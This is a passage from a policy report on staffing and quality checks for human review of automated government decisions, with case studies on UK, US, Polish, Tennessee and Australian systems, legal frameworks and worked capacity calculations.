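The Home Office has built a similar difference in effort into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a tool that recommends enforcement steps, including detention and removal from the UK. Caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, on the charity's August 2025 complaint. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the data protection regulator that staff consider every recommendation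 and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even without targets, rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting one.

Polish job centres had worked in much the same way. From 2014 to 2019 they all had to use software that sorted unemployed people, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. It used 24 data points to place each person in one of three categories, which determined the help on offer, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that clerks could change the result, but the software recorded the change and they were supposed to type in a justification. Many clerks treated the software's result as final, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. Others changed the category to suit what the unemployed person wanted, so a change did not prove that the clerk had reviewed the case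 carefully.

An agency can even out the effort of accepting and rejecting a recommendation by asking for a short reason in both cases. At two minutes each, reasons for 3,000 reviews a week would take 100 hours, or the time of four officers. The agency could also let officers reject a recommendation with one click and pass the correction to a colleague, if the colleague has time to make it. The consultants' plan for MiDAS would have made disagreeing take more effort, by requiring a manager's approval only when examiners disagreed.

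### The US student-record terminations of 2025

In March 2025, US immigration officials began checking nearly 1.3 million foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, a federal database that includes missing persons and people whom the police arrested but prosecutors never charged. Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, explained the operation to Judge Ana Reyes on 29 April, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025).

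Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran the names in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits and cut these to just over 6,400 after further checks, mainly to confirm that each hit was the right person. DHS sent the names in daily spreadsheets to the State Department, which replied over about three weeks. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas and listed other students whose visas had already expired. DHS then terminated the students' records in SEVIS, the database it uses to track foreign students.

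Emails show that DHS sent the State Department a batch of 735 names at 4.58 p.m. on 1 April and received a reply at 3.35 p.m. the next day. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS official gave the instruction to terminate every record. That left little more than a second per name, so the official must have relied on checks others had already made.

Those checks were a little less hurried. Twenty people working 40 hours a week for three weeks would have had about nine minutes for each of the 16,000 hits, and ten people working for two weeks would have had three minutes. Contractors would have added to this time, but running the names used some of it. Watson called the process a case-by-case review, in which staff sorted the hits by charge and outcome.

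The main problem was what the staff checked, because a correct match with the crime database didn't show that a student had broken the conditions of their stay. A later quality check found only 23 cases, about 0.4 per cent of the 6,400, in which the student and the person in the database were different people. Police had stopped Akshar Patel, an information systems student, for speeding and cited him for reckless driving. The government's file on him recorded "case dismissed", and he had already told the authorities about the citation at least twice. His SEVIS record nevertheless listed failure to maintain his status as the reason for termination. The government's lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout and that this was not necessarily the right reason to select.

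It remains unclear whether the review spared anyone, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. A lawyer for about 125 of the students told the court that none had received any warning. Some schools told students they couldn't attend classes, and Patel could attend his only because Reyes had issued a temporary order.

By the time of the hearing, hundreds of plaintiffs had filed about 60 lawsuits. By 25 April, judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases, WYSU (2025) reported. That day the Justice Department said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency responsible, was restoring the records, at least temporarily. A new ICE policy, dated the next day, allowed staff to terminate a record because of a revoked visa only after confirming that the State Department had revoked the visa. ICE kept its broad discretion to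 terminate records for other reasons.

At an hour and a half each, 6,400 full reviews would have taken 9,600 hours, or about 19 weeks for twenty officers with 25 productive hours a week each. DHS could have shortened the list by first removing dismissed charges and missing persons. Alternatively, as Reyes suggested, it could have written to the universities and asked them to look into the cases while the students' records stayed active.

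### Four tests of review quality

A manager can check whether reviews are thorough by looking at time per case, the override rate, agreement between reviewers and the share of planted errors that officers catch. Time per case is the easiest to measure, because most case software records when an officer opens and closes a file. The manager can time experienced officers to find the shortest time in which anyone can read a typical file, then count the reviews that took less. The average can hide rushed reviews. If half the reviews take 5 minutes and half take 85, the average is 45. A long review isn't necessarily careful either, since an officer may leave a file open over lunch.

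#### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that officers reject. In each row of this invented example, officers review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, a rate of 2 per cent.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful officers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
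| Weak software, hurried officers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Weak software, careless changes | 100 | 5 | 15 | 110 |

In the last row, the review makes things worse, because the software alone would have made only 100 wrong decisions. You can't tell these cases apart from the rate alone. But if the rate halves as the workload doubles, while the software and the mix of cases stay the same, officers are probably missing more errors.

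#### Agreement between two reviewers

If two officers review the same cases separately, the cases on which they disagree show where at least one of them is wrong. But Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when both people have seen the same suggestion. Two officers who each reject 2 per cent of recommendations at random will agree in 96 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, allows for this:

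*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

If the officers agree in 97 per cent of cases, kappa is only about 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The second officer should therefore see the evidence but not the recommendation or the first officer's decision. A third officer can settle disagreements. Even then, the first two may agree because they follow the same faulty guidance, as could have happened with Carer's Allowance earnings.

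The agency can measure automation bias by asking officers to decide a sample of cases before they see the recommendation, then letting them revise their decisions afterward. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of how often a wrong recommendation changes a decision that was right at first.

#### Planted errors

To plant an error, a manager adds a case with a known mistake to an officer's normal work. The best cases to use are old decisions that a tribunal has overturned, with the names and dates changed. Staff should know that the agency runs these tests but not which cases are planted. The software must stop planted cases from producing a real letter or debt.

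Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60 per cent. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 46 to 72 per cent. If the same officers also made 20 justified corrections in 1,000 real cases, those cases probably contained about 33 errors, of which they missed 13. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may be harder. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which human inspectors missed a larger share of errors when errors were rare, and planting errors makes them less rare. The agency should also plant a few correct recommendations that look odd, to measure how often officers wrongly change them.

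Fifty planted cases take about 75 hours to review, or a week's work for three officers. The agency should spread them over busy and quiet days, because their main purpose is to show whether officers miss more when they have more to do.

### Holding the workload below the point where errors rise

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes using such results to limit daily workload. For each type of task, an institution would plot missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals against daily workload. It would keep the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise, and occasionally plant errors to check that quality had not slipped. It would also cap the total hours staff spend on reviews each week. A case would count as finished only after a review of the required depth, and unfinished cases would carry over to the next week.

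The proposal proves by simple mathematics that reviewers never work more than the capped hours, however many cases arrive. It also proves that the backlog stays within bounds only if the institution limits the work it admits. If the work starts level with the cap and grows by 30 per cent a year, the institution can admit less than half of it after three years. Hiring only delays this shortfall, and at that growth rate doubling the staff delays it by just 2.6 years.

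The proposal assumes that errors start to rise at a workload the institution can identify, and that reviewers remain careful below it. It describes its basic capacity condition as an "uncalibrated hypothesis". It also simulates a broader scheme that limits submissions per person and makes complex ones more costly to submit. In the simulation, this scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The growth rates and effects were assumed, so this result is not a forecast for any real agency.

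Finding the right workload may also be hard, because busy days could show fewer errors than quiet ones even if overload harms reviews. Officers finish more cases when the cases are easy, and managers may give more work to their best staff. To avoid this bias, the agency can randomly assign different workloads to comparable teams for a few weeks. In the worked example, one team might review three cases a day and another five. If the teams' true miss rates are 10 and 20 per cent, each team needs about 200 planted errors for the trial to have a good chance of showing the difference.

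*Flow-by-Flow* is meant for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit a document and AI makes writing one easy. A benefits agency would have to limit its own notices rather than people's appeals because, according to the proposal, limiting how many cases a person may bring is much harder to justify in a court than at a journal.

### When a check only adds delay

More checks don't always lead to better decisions. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, criticised draft US rules that set the same minimum safeguards for every AI tool with a meaningful influence on a benefit decision. On a broad reading, software that turns a scanned form into text would have needed the same safeguards as software that refuses a claim. They argue that such requirements often do little to address the causes of harm and can make even simple improvements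 too expensive.

Delay also harms claimants. American states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but less than 60 per cent when applications surged. A process run by people can be inaccurate too. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the US food aid programme, were wrong or came without proper notice. Martin and colleagues recommend matching the scrutiny to how much the software decides by itself, and having officials regularly check a random sample of its output.

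Martin and colleagues' argument is strongest when a mistake does little harm and someone will notice it later anyway. Checking 10,000 scanned forms a week for ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, the work of 67 officers. Checking a random 200 would take 33 hours and still show whether the software had begun to misread many forms. The argument is much weaker when a decision stops someone's income or accuses them of fraud. A few minutes spent reading Patel's file would have shown that the case against him was over. Martin and colleagues themselves call for closer oversight of fraud detection.

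A manager can test whether a check is worth keeping by sending a random half of the cases through it, with planted errors in both halves. If a second signature adds four days and just as many planted errors get through with it as without it, the agency should drop the signature, unless the law requires it, and give the first reviewer more time.

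## Protecting people while their cases wait

Giving reviewers enough time for each case can make other people wait longer. The wait does more harm if the agency acts on its decision before the review ends. A woman whose review takes fourteen weeks can still pay the rent if her benefit continues during that time, but if the agency stops it first, she may lose her home before a reviewer finds the mistake.

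### Three rules for the wait

An agency can put its decision into effect at once, suspend it until a reviewer has ruled, or let it lapse if the review misses a deadline. In England, for example, if a council doesn't answer a motorist's formal challenge to a parking penalty within 56 days, the challenge legally counts as accepted.

| Rule | Who bears the cost of delay | The agency's reason to hire reviewers |
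|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | The person, even if the decision is wrong | Weak, because a longer queue costs it little |
| Suspension | The agency, which keeps paying or collects later | Grows with each week of delay |
| Lapse | The person until the deadline, then the agency | Strong near the deadline, but a hurried decision also meets it |

In the worked example, 500 people a week ask for an internal review. Suppose reviews take fourteen weeks, so 7,000 are open at any time. Suppose also that each person is contesting the loss of a $300 weekly benefit and that 60 per cent of them will win. If benefits stop immediately, the 4,200 people who will win go without a total of $1.26 million a week. The agency owes them that money however long the reviews take, so it saves no money by working faster.

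If benefits continue during the wait, the agency pays $840,000 a week to the 2,800 people who will lose their cases. Cutting the wait to seven weeks would halve that, saving $420,000 a week. The agency would first have to finish 3,500 extra reviews, which would take one officer 560 weeks and cost $1.12 million at $2,000 a week. The savings would cover that cost in under three weeks. The agency has less incentive to shorten the wait if it can recover the payments from people who lose. It also has less incentive in debt cases, because suspending recovery only postpones its income.

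A lapse rule gives people an end date, but it also cancels valid debts. An agency short of reviewers might confirm decisions on the last day without reading them, so it needs the quality checks described earlier as well as the deadline.

### Hearings before benefits stop

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop welfare payments before offering recipients an evidentiary hearing. Stopping payments during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court accepted that its ruling would cost money, but thought the state could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, expected governments to respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively before paying them. An agency could cause a similar delay by moving officers from new claims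 to hearings, so planners should watch the waiting times for both.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the Social Security Administration to stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors:

- What the person stands to lose.
- The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk.
- The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

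Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the decisions rested largely on doctors' written reports. The Court therefore thought an earlier hearing would add less than in *Goldberg*, even though people waited more than a year for a final decision after losing their benefits. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3 per cent overall to 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsiderations, depending on the denominator.

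A planner can apply the same test to software. Michigan's reviewers eventually reversed about 70 per cent of the MiDAS fraud findings, and a risk of error that high justifies an expensive safeguard. More notices make hearings a greater burden, but this is a weaker argument against holding them when the agency created the extra work by automating, because it can reduce that work by sending fewer notices.

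States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, under federal regulations that require hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standard. A state must normally take final action within 90 days of an appeal. If it ends someone's cover without the required advance notice, it must restore the cover until after a hearing.

New applications have separate deadlines. An earlier Tennessee case, *Wilson, et al v. Gordon, et al*, concerned the state's duty to decide applications based on disability within 90 days and all others within 45. An applicant whose decision is late has a right to a hearing, but the application isn't approved automatically. A state with too few hearing officers can therefore miss the hearing deadline too.

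### Tennessee's Medicaid system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced a computer system called TEDS to decide who was eligible. People who had lost their cover brought a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, on behalf of nearly everyone removed since then. Judge Waverly Crenshaw held a five-day trial in November 2023 and ruled largely in their favour in August 2024.

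The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that programming errors and design defects in TEDS had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category of eligibility. It also found that TennCare had ignored information it already had. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families explains in *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) that federal law requires a state to check the other categories before it ends someone's coverage. TennCare nevertheless told people in its notices that it had considered all of them.

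The notices also cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the rule that applied. TennCare knew for more than three years that it had to be specific, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024).

Skai, a child with spina bifida, was one of the people TennCare removed. The agency asked for proof of income, got no reply, and told her family on 3 July 2019 that her cover would end on 23 July. She should have been moved to another eligibility category, but TEDS made an error. Her mother, who said she had not received the notice, appealed by telephone on 24 July, the day before Skai was due to have an MRI.

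People had 40 days to appeal, but only those who appealed within 20 days kept their cover while they waited. Skai's mother missed the 20-day deadline by one day. In August she called again because Skai had surgery coming up. TennCare restored the cover on 4 November, four days after a legal aid group pointed out that the appeal had passed the 90-day limit. By then Skai had been uninsured for more than three months. TennCare backdated her cover, which can pay old bills but can't help a family that has already postponed treatment.

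Another claimant, Ms Vaughn, appealed in time and kept her cover for the eleven months until TennCare approved her in the right category. But when she tried to book a ride to her doctor, the transport company's records showed that she had no cover. An agency that suspends a decision has to make sure its contractors know about the suspension.

#### Late hearings

From March 2019 to October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals. It resolved 84 per cent of them in the person's favour without a hearing. Of the 6,706 appeals that reached a hearing, 3,206 (48 per cent) took more than 90 days to get there. TennCare's deputy head of appeals believed that about 800 people had not received continued cover after their appeals passed the 90-day limit.

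Crenshaw still ruled for the state on late hearings. Federal officials had temporarily waived the 90-day limit on the condition that TennCare cover people until it decided their appeals. Both sides agreed that the waiver was in force, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the delays would have been lawful without the waiver.

After the pandemic, TennCare's policy was to grant coverage automatically once an appeal passed 90 days. This is a milder version of a lapse rule, because the person can still lose the appeal. It makes delay expensive for the agency, but people who miss the 20-day deadline may be uninsured for the first three months of their appeal.

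#### Where the case stands

Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had broken the law but did not decide the remedy. The two sides had 30 days to choose a mediator and then up to four months to draw up a plan, according to Stephenson (2024). The ruling is not yet final or open to appeal, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed. In November 2025 the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, still described the remedy as undecided and said a court hearing would follow if mediation failed. It is unclear whether the parties have since agreed on a remedy.

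The plaintiffs want TennCare to restore coverage to all class members who still lack it, pending a proper reassessment. TennCare (2024) objected that this would reinstate hundreds of thousands of people who had given no evidence at the trial. Crenshaw put off the question of whether the state could afford it.

A later Supreme Court decision may make similar cases harder to bring. In 2025 the justices ruled 6–3 that patients could not sue to enforce Medicaid's guarantee that they can choose their provider, according to George Washington University's *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*. States may use the ruling's reasoning against other claims under the Medicaid Act, although the case was not about hearings. Constitutional claims, as in *Goldberg*, have a separate legal basis.

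### Pausing debt recovery in Australia and Michigan

During Robodebt, debt collectors pursued Ms C and Ms H while both were waiting for a reassessment. The Royal Commission's recommendation 18.1 called for a policy under which staff would not start or continue recovery "while a debt is being reviewed or disputed" (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). The policy would also give people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency referred it for recovery.

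The word "disputed" could protect someone who has objected by phone but not yet filed a formal request, although the recommendation still lets staff continue where they have express legal authority. The pause also needs to last until the person receives a decision. In Ms C's and Ms H's cases, an officer had wrongly marked the work as complete, so a pause tied to the file's status would have ended too soon.

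In November 2023 the Australian government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. How well a pause works will depend on the wording of the debt policy and whether staff and outside collectors follow it.

In 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency took Grant Bauserman's tax refund during his appeal. In January 2023, the agency announced that it had stopped collecting overpayments on claims filed since 1 March 2020 while it dealt with pending protests and appeals. The halt did not cover claims from the years when MiDAS made automatic fraud findings. The agency had also waived more than 76,000 overpayments from the pandemic, worth $555 million, or about $7,300 each. It made the announcement in reply to a critical audit and did not say how many people the halt had protected.

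### Whether a pause attracts weak appeals

Someone who expects to lose may still appeal if appealing postpones a payment. The UK Home Office supports destitute asylum seekers during their appeals, and appellants withdrew a third of the asylum appeals that closed in 2025. Some of those appeals may have been weak from the start, but people also withdraw for other reasons.

People in Tennessee who appealed promptly kept their health cover during the appeal. They withdrew fewer than 2 per cent of these appeals and won most of the rest without a hearing, so it is unlikely that most were just attempts to gain time. But some people may have won simply by sending a missing document, and TennCare stopped its yearly renewals during the pandemic, which could have made it more willing to settle. Neither country's figures show how many people would have appealed without the protection. An agency could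 find out by introducing the protection in some randomly chosen offices first.

Reviewing weak appeals can cost more than the delay in collecting money. Suppose a pause in the worked example attracts 250 extra hopeless appeals a week from people who would otherwise repay $40 a week. With a seven-week wait, each week's appeals delay $70,000 in repayments. Reviewing them takes 40 officers, at an unrecoverable cost of $80,000 a week.

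TennCare tried to reduce this work by screening appeals. Under its "valid factual dispute" policy, it refused hearings to people it believed had not raised a real dispute about the facts. It told the court that the policy screened out only appeals that challenged the law itself. But one mother, Ms Turner, told TennCare that she had not received its request for information, and that two of her children should have insurance like the rest of the family. TennCare closed their appeals without a hearing.

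The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that the policy, as TennCare applied it, violated the Medicaid Act and the Constitution. Another 5,767 timely appeals ended without a hearing, a withdrawal or a result in the person's favour, though not necessarily all because of this policy. Judge Crenshaw approved of a different shortcut, which is to grant strong appeals without a hearing. An agency can schedule early hearings for weak appeals, which also ends the pause sooner.

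### When continued payments become a debt

Suspending a debt doesn't increase it if the agency charges no interest, but continuing someone's benefits during an appeal can create a new debt if they lose. Federal Medicaid rules let a state recover the cost of care it provided only because of the losing appeal. In the earlier example, someone who receives $300 a week for fourteen weeks and then loses could owe $4,200. British carers built up debts in a similar way while alerts about their earnings went unchecked.

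In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court recognised that when people poor enough to need welfare lose their cases, the state will probably never recover what it paid them while they waited. A debt can still cause them years of worry, so the agency should explain the risk in the notice and let people decline continued payments. People who win owe nothing back, and stopping their payments would have left them without money they were entitled to.

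The agency can also limit recovery to payments made before its own review deadline. If it promises a review within seven weeks and takes fourteen, the person owes at most $2,100 and the agency absorbs the other $2,100. The agency therefore still has a financial reason to hire reviewers.

### People who can't appeal on their own

A pause that begins only when someone appeals doesn't protect people who can't appeal. More than 500,000 people lost TennCare cover in the year after renewals restarted in April 2023, and more than 300,000 of them had not answered the renewal packet, according to Nashville Scene. Some had probably moved away or found other insurance, but others may never have seen the packet. Faith Grace, one of the plaintiffs, has a disability that affects her movement, thinking and eyesight, and she can't regularly collect her post. TennCare mailed her a packet in May 2023 and gave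 her until 20 June to return it.

People who missed a deadline could ask for an exception if they had a good reason, but TennCare left this out of its termination notices. It argued that people who knew about the exception might delay appealing. It gave a similar reason for not clearly explaining that people could regain cover by sending missing documents within 90 days of losing it. Crenshaw found no credible evidence for this second argument and ruled that both omissions violated the Constitution. People made about 70 per cent of appeals by telephone and couldn't correct mistakes in what staff had written down, because TennCare did not send them a copy.

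Local agencies were supposed to help people in person, but they helped only four people with renewals in April 2023 and three in May. A single official decided all requests for disability adjustments, and she had granted none for renewals since at least 2020. TennCare could have programmed TEDS to record such requests but had not.

Crenshaw called the official's office disorganised and understaffed, but he ruled for the state on both kinds of help. The plaintiffs had asked whether TennCare had any system for disability adjustments, and he found that it did, if only in name. They also had not identified anyone who had asked for help in person and been refused. This is a poor test for planners to copy, because the people who most need help may be the least able to ask for it.

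The Robodebt commission recommended finding these people earlier. It said Services Australia should record any circumstances that affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, and that this record should not expire automatically. Before starting a programme, the agency should work out with advocacy groups which vulnerable people the programme might affect and how to treat them. The commission also wanted more face-to-face help and social workers, and suggested a telephone line for advocates.

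Much of this work happens before any appeal, so the agency has to add the time to its estimate of hours per notice. If 5 per cent of 10,000 weekly notices concern people with a recorded difficulty, and an officer spends half an hour contacting each person, the agency needs ten more officers. It should hold each of those decisions until the officer has spoken to the person or someone who helps them. If nobody answers after several attempts, a second officer should check the evidence before the agency stops a payment or starts collecting a debt.

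## Approving an expansion

An expansion usually needs approval from someone who did not design it, such as a minister, an agency head or a finance ministry. The approver has to rely on what officials choose to disclose. When Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt in 2015, for example, the proposal it was given left out income averaging.

Most of the rules below give individuals a right to a human reviewer in some form, and several describe the reviewer, but none requires an agency to show, before expanding, that it has enough reviewers.

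| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Human review | Reviewer's competence and authority | Staff numbers or waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Guaranteed for decisions based on consent or a contract; otherwise national law sets the safeguards | In regulators' guidelines only | One month to report action on a request, or up to three; no staffing rule |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Yes | In guidance only | Neither |
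| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Oversight by staff, but no right to request a review | Yes, with training and support | Two people, for biometric identification only |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal departments | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Training for staff | Neither |
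| US memorandum M-25-21 | In force for federal agencies | Yes, where appropriate | Training for staff | Review must be timely, with no set period |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable | Yes | Neither |

### What the rules leave open

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It expressly guarantees human intervention for decisions based on a contract or on the person's consent. Benefits agencies usually rely on a statute instead, so national law has to supply the safeguards. An agency can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign each decision, because European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit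 score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Agencies may now leave most of their significant decisions to software if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, which many disability benefits depend on. None of this applies when a person has been meaningfully involved in the decision. The data protection regulator says in its guidance that this person should have the authority and competence to disagree with the software. But an officer who has both could still miss most of the errors if given only two minutes per case.

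Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act doesn't define it, and Article 26 also lets the organisation arrange its own resources. Article 27 comes closest to requiring an approval document. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's risks to fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe their arrangements for oversight and complaints. An agency could attach its staffing calculation, but it doesn't have to.

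The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act won't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have applied to Robodebt's averaging or to the logic trees in MiDAS.

Canada's directive specifies who approves a system. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. The head of the department must approve systems at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve those at the fourth. The immigration department says that officers make every refusal, which would meet the requirement for a human decision however little time they spend on each file.

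The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. An agency must assess the likely effects and costs of such a system in advance, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum does not bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and most of Medicaid.

### What remains of Colorado's review right

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both, called the first version "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

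Its definition of a proper review is among the best available. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarises it, the reviewer must be trained for the job and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, know the system's limitations and not default to its output.

Colorado's 2024 law promised an appeal with human review where technically feasible. *Senate Bill 26-189* offers review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An organisation with thousands of requests could argue that reviewing them all would cost too much, so the right may be weakest when the most people need it. Under the new law, organisations must explain an adverse decision within 30 days, but they have no deadline for the review that follows. The attorney general must issue rules on reviews by January and could perhaps add a deadline.

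It is also unclear how much the law will help benefit claimants. It covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include state agencies. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like MiDAS. Someone who is refused a review gains no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review, and must usually first give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

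### Australia's response to the Robodebt commission

The Royal Commission recommended (15.5 and 15.6) that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services, when costing compliance programmes, record the basis for every assumption and the source of the data, and give that record to the Department of Finance for testing. With such a record for Robodebt, Finance could have asked why old discrepancies that officers had passed over would yield so much money, and who would answer the recipients.

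The Australian Government accepted both recommendations in its *Government Response*. Its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) listed 15.6 as implemented and 15.5 as ongoing. This is odd, since the agencies can't give Finance a record they haven't made. The procedure for handing over the record may have been ready before the agencies had changed how they prepare it.

The government also reported that it had implemented a rule requiring new proposals to state whether they need a change in the law. It chose to give Cabinet short summaries of legal issues instead of the full advice. Summaries are easier to read, but the 2015 proposal shows how much they can leave out.

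Recommendation 17.1 called for a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain explanations on departmental websites, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could check. Recommendation 17.2 called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The commission asked the government only to "consider" these changes, so ministers could accept the recommendations without promising a law.

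By September 2026 neither recommendation had become law. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In 2026 it assigned the attorney-general to lead work on a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill to carry out both recommendations. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to a news report on Chaney's website (2026).

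Chaney's bill would require a risk assessment before an agency automates decisions, a human override for high-risk uses and a public register of systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would audit the systems. These details come from a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The summary lists no staffing requirement.

In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney said that for most of a year an automated tool determined support packages for older Australians, and staff could not override results they believed were wrong. The government agreed to a fix after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but she said it applies only to "clearly incorrect" results. Hiring more assessors would not have solved this problem, because staff had no power to change the outcome.

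A new law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme raised similar concerns. In June, Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, warned that the bill would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. In August, Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that Parliament had passed the bill amid denials about automation. It is unclear whether the final version includes the safeguards Santow and Sacher wanted.

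#### Who audits the agency

An auditor also needs staff and access. Departments had misled the Ombudsman's office about Robodebt, and a later government bill would make it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance from the Ombudsman. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, said A$2.3 million over four years and A$700,000 in ongoing funding would support the changes, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The money was for the complaints team. At A$150,000 per employee, A$700,000 a year would pay for fewer than five people, who could not also audit every automated system in the federal government.

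The commission also wanted the government to bring back the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that could examine how agencies make decisions, and to publish important first-instance tribunal rulings on social security (Attorney-General's Department). Parliament re-established the council in the law that created the new tribunal. Published rulings would let an auditor see when a tribunal keeps rejecting the same method, as happened with averaging.

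### Why a right without a budget can fail

Suppose a legislature gives everyone in the worked example a right to internal review. The agency receives 500 requests a week, enough to keep 80 officers busy, but the budget pays for only 20, who finish 125 reviews a week. After a year, 19,500 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue then will wait about three years. Every review could still fully meet Colorado's definition. A legal deadline wouldn't create capacity, as Tennessee's late hearings showed.

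Governments can also report progress on access to review without funding it. In recommendation 12.4, the Robodebt commission asked the government to take account of the public value of legal aid and community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding. The Australian Government listed this as implemented, citing the terms of reference of a review. A planner can't tell from that whether any more lawyers are available to help people appeal.

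### Whether staffing belongs in law

Legislators have good reasons not to set staff numbers in law. The staff hours needed per notice change as letters, software and claimants change, so a ratio that is right this year may be wasteful or inadequate the next. A fixed number of appeals officers could also force a manager to take staff from new claims, leaving other people without money. Elected legislatures decide how to divide public funds between benefits, hospitals and courts, and a judge who orders one agency to hire reviewers can't see what other services will lose. The EU took this view when it let organisations arrange their own resources for oversight.

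But a law could leave managers that freedom and still require the agency to publish its expected workload, how many trained staff it has and the longest wait it will accept, without prescribing the figures. A legislature can't sensibly decide whether to pay for 480 officers if the proposal lists only the expected savings. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but Santow and Sacher put the eventual cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion.

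In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) similarly argues that people should be able to get an impartial second review on a published timeline, and that a successful challenge should correct the underlying rule as well as the individual result. Correcting the rule also saves staff time, because the agency no longer has to review the same mistake in every case. Abiri focuses on what makes people accept a decision as rightful and doesn't estimate how many reviewers these reviews would require. An agency that published a timeline without making that estimate would probably miss its deadlines.

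### The approval checklist

The person who approves the expansion should receive this page with the evidence attached. If an item is missing, they should refuse the request or approve fewer notices.

| What the agency must show | Evidence required | Not sufficient |
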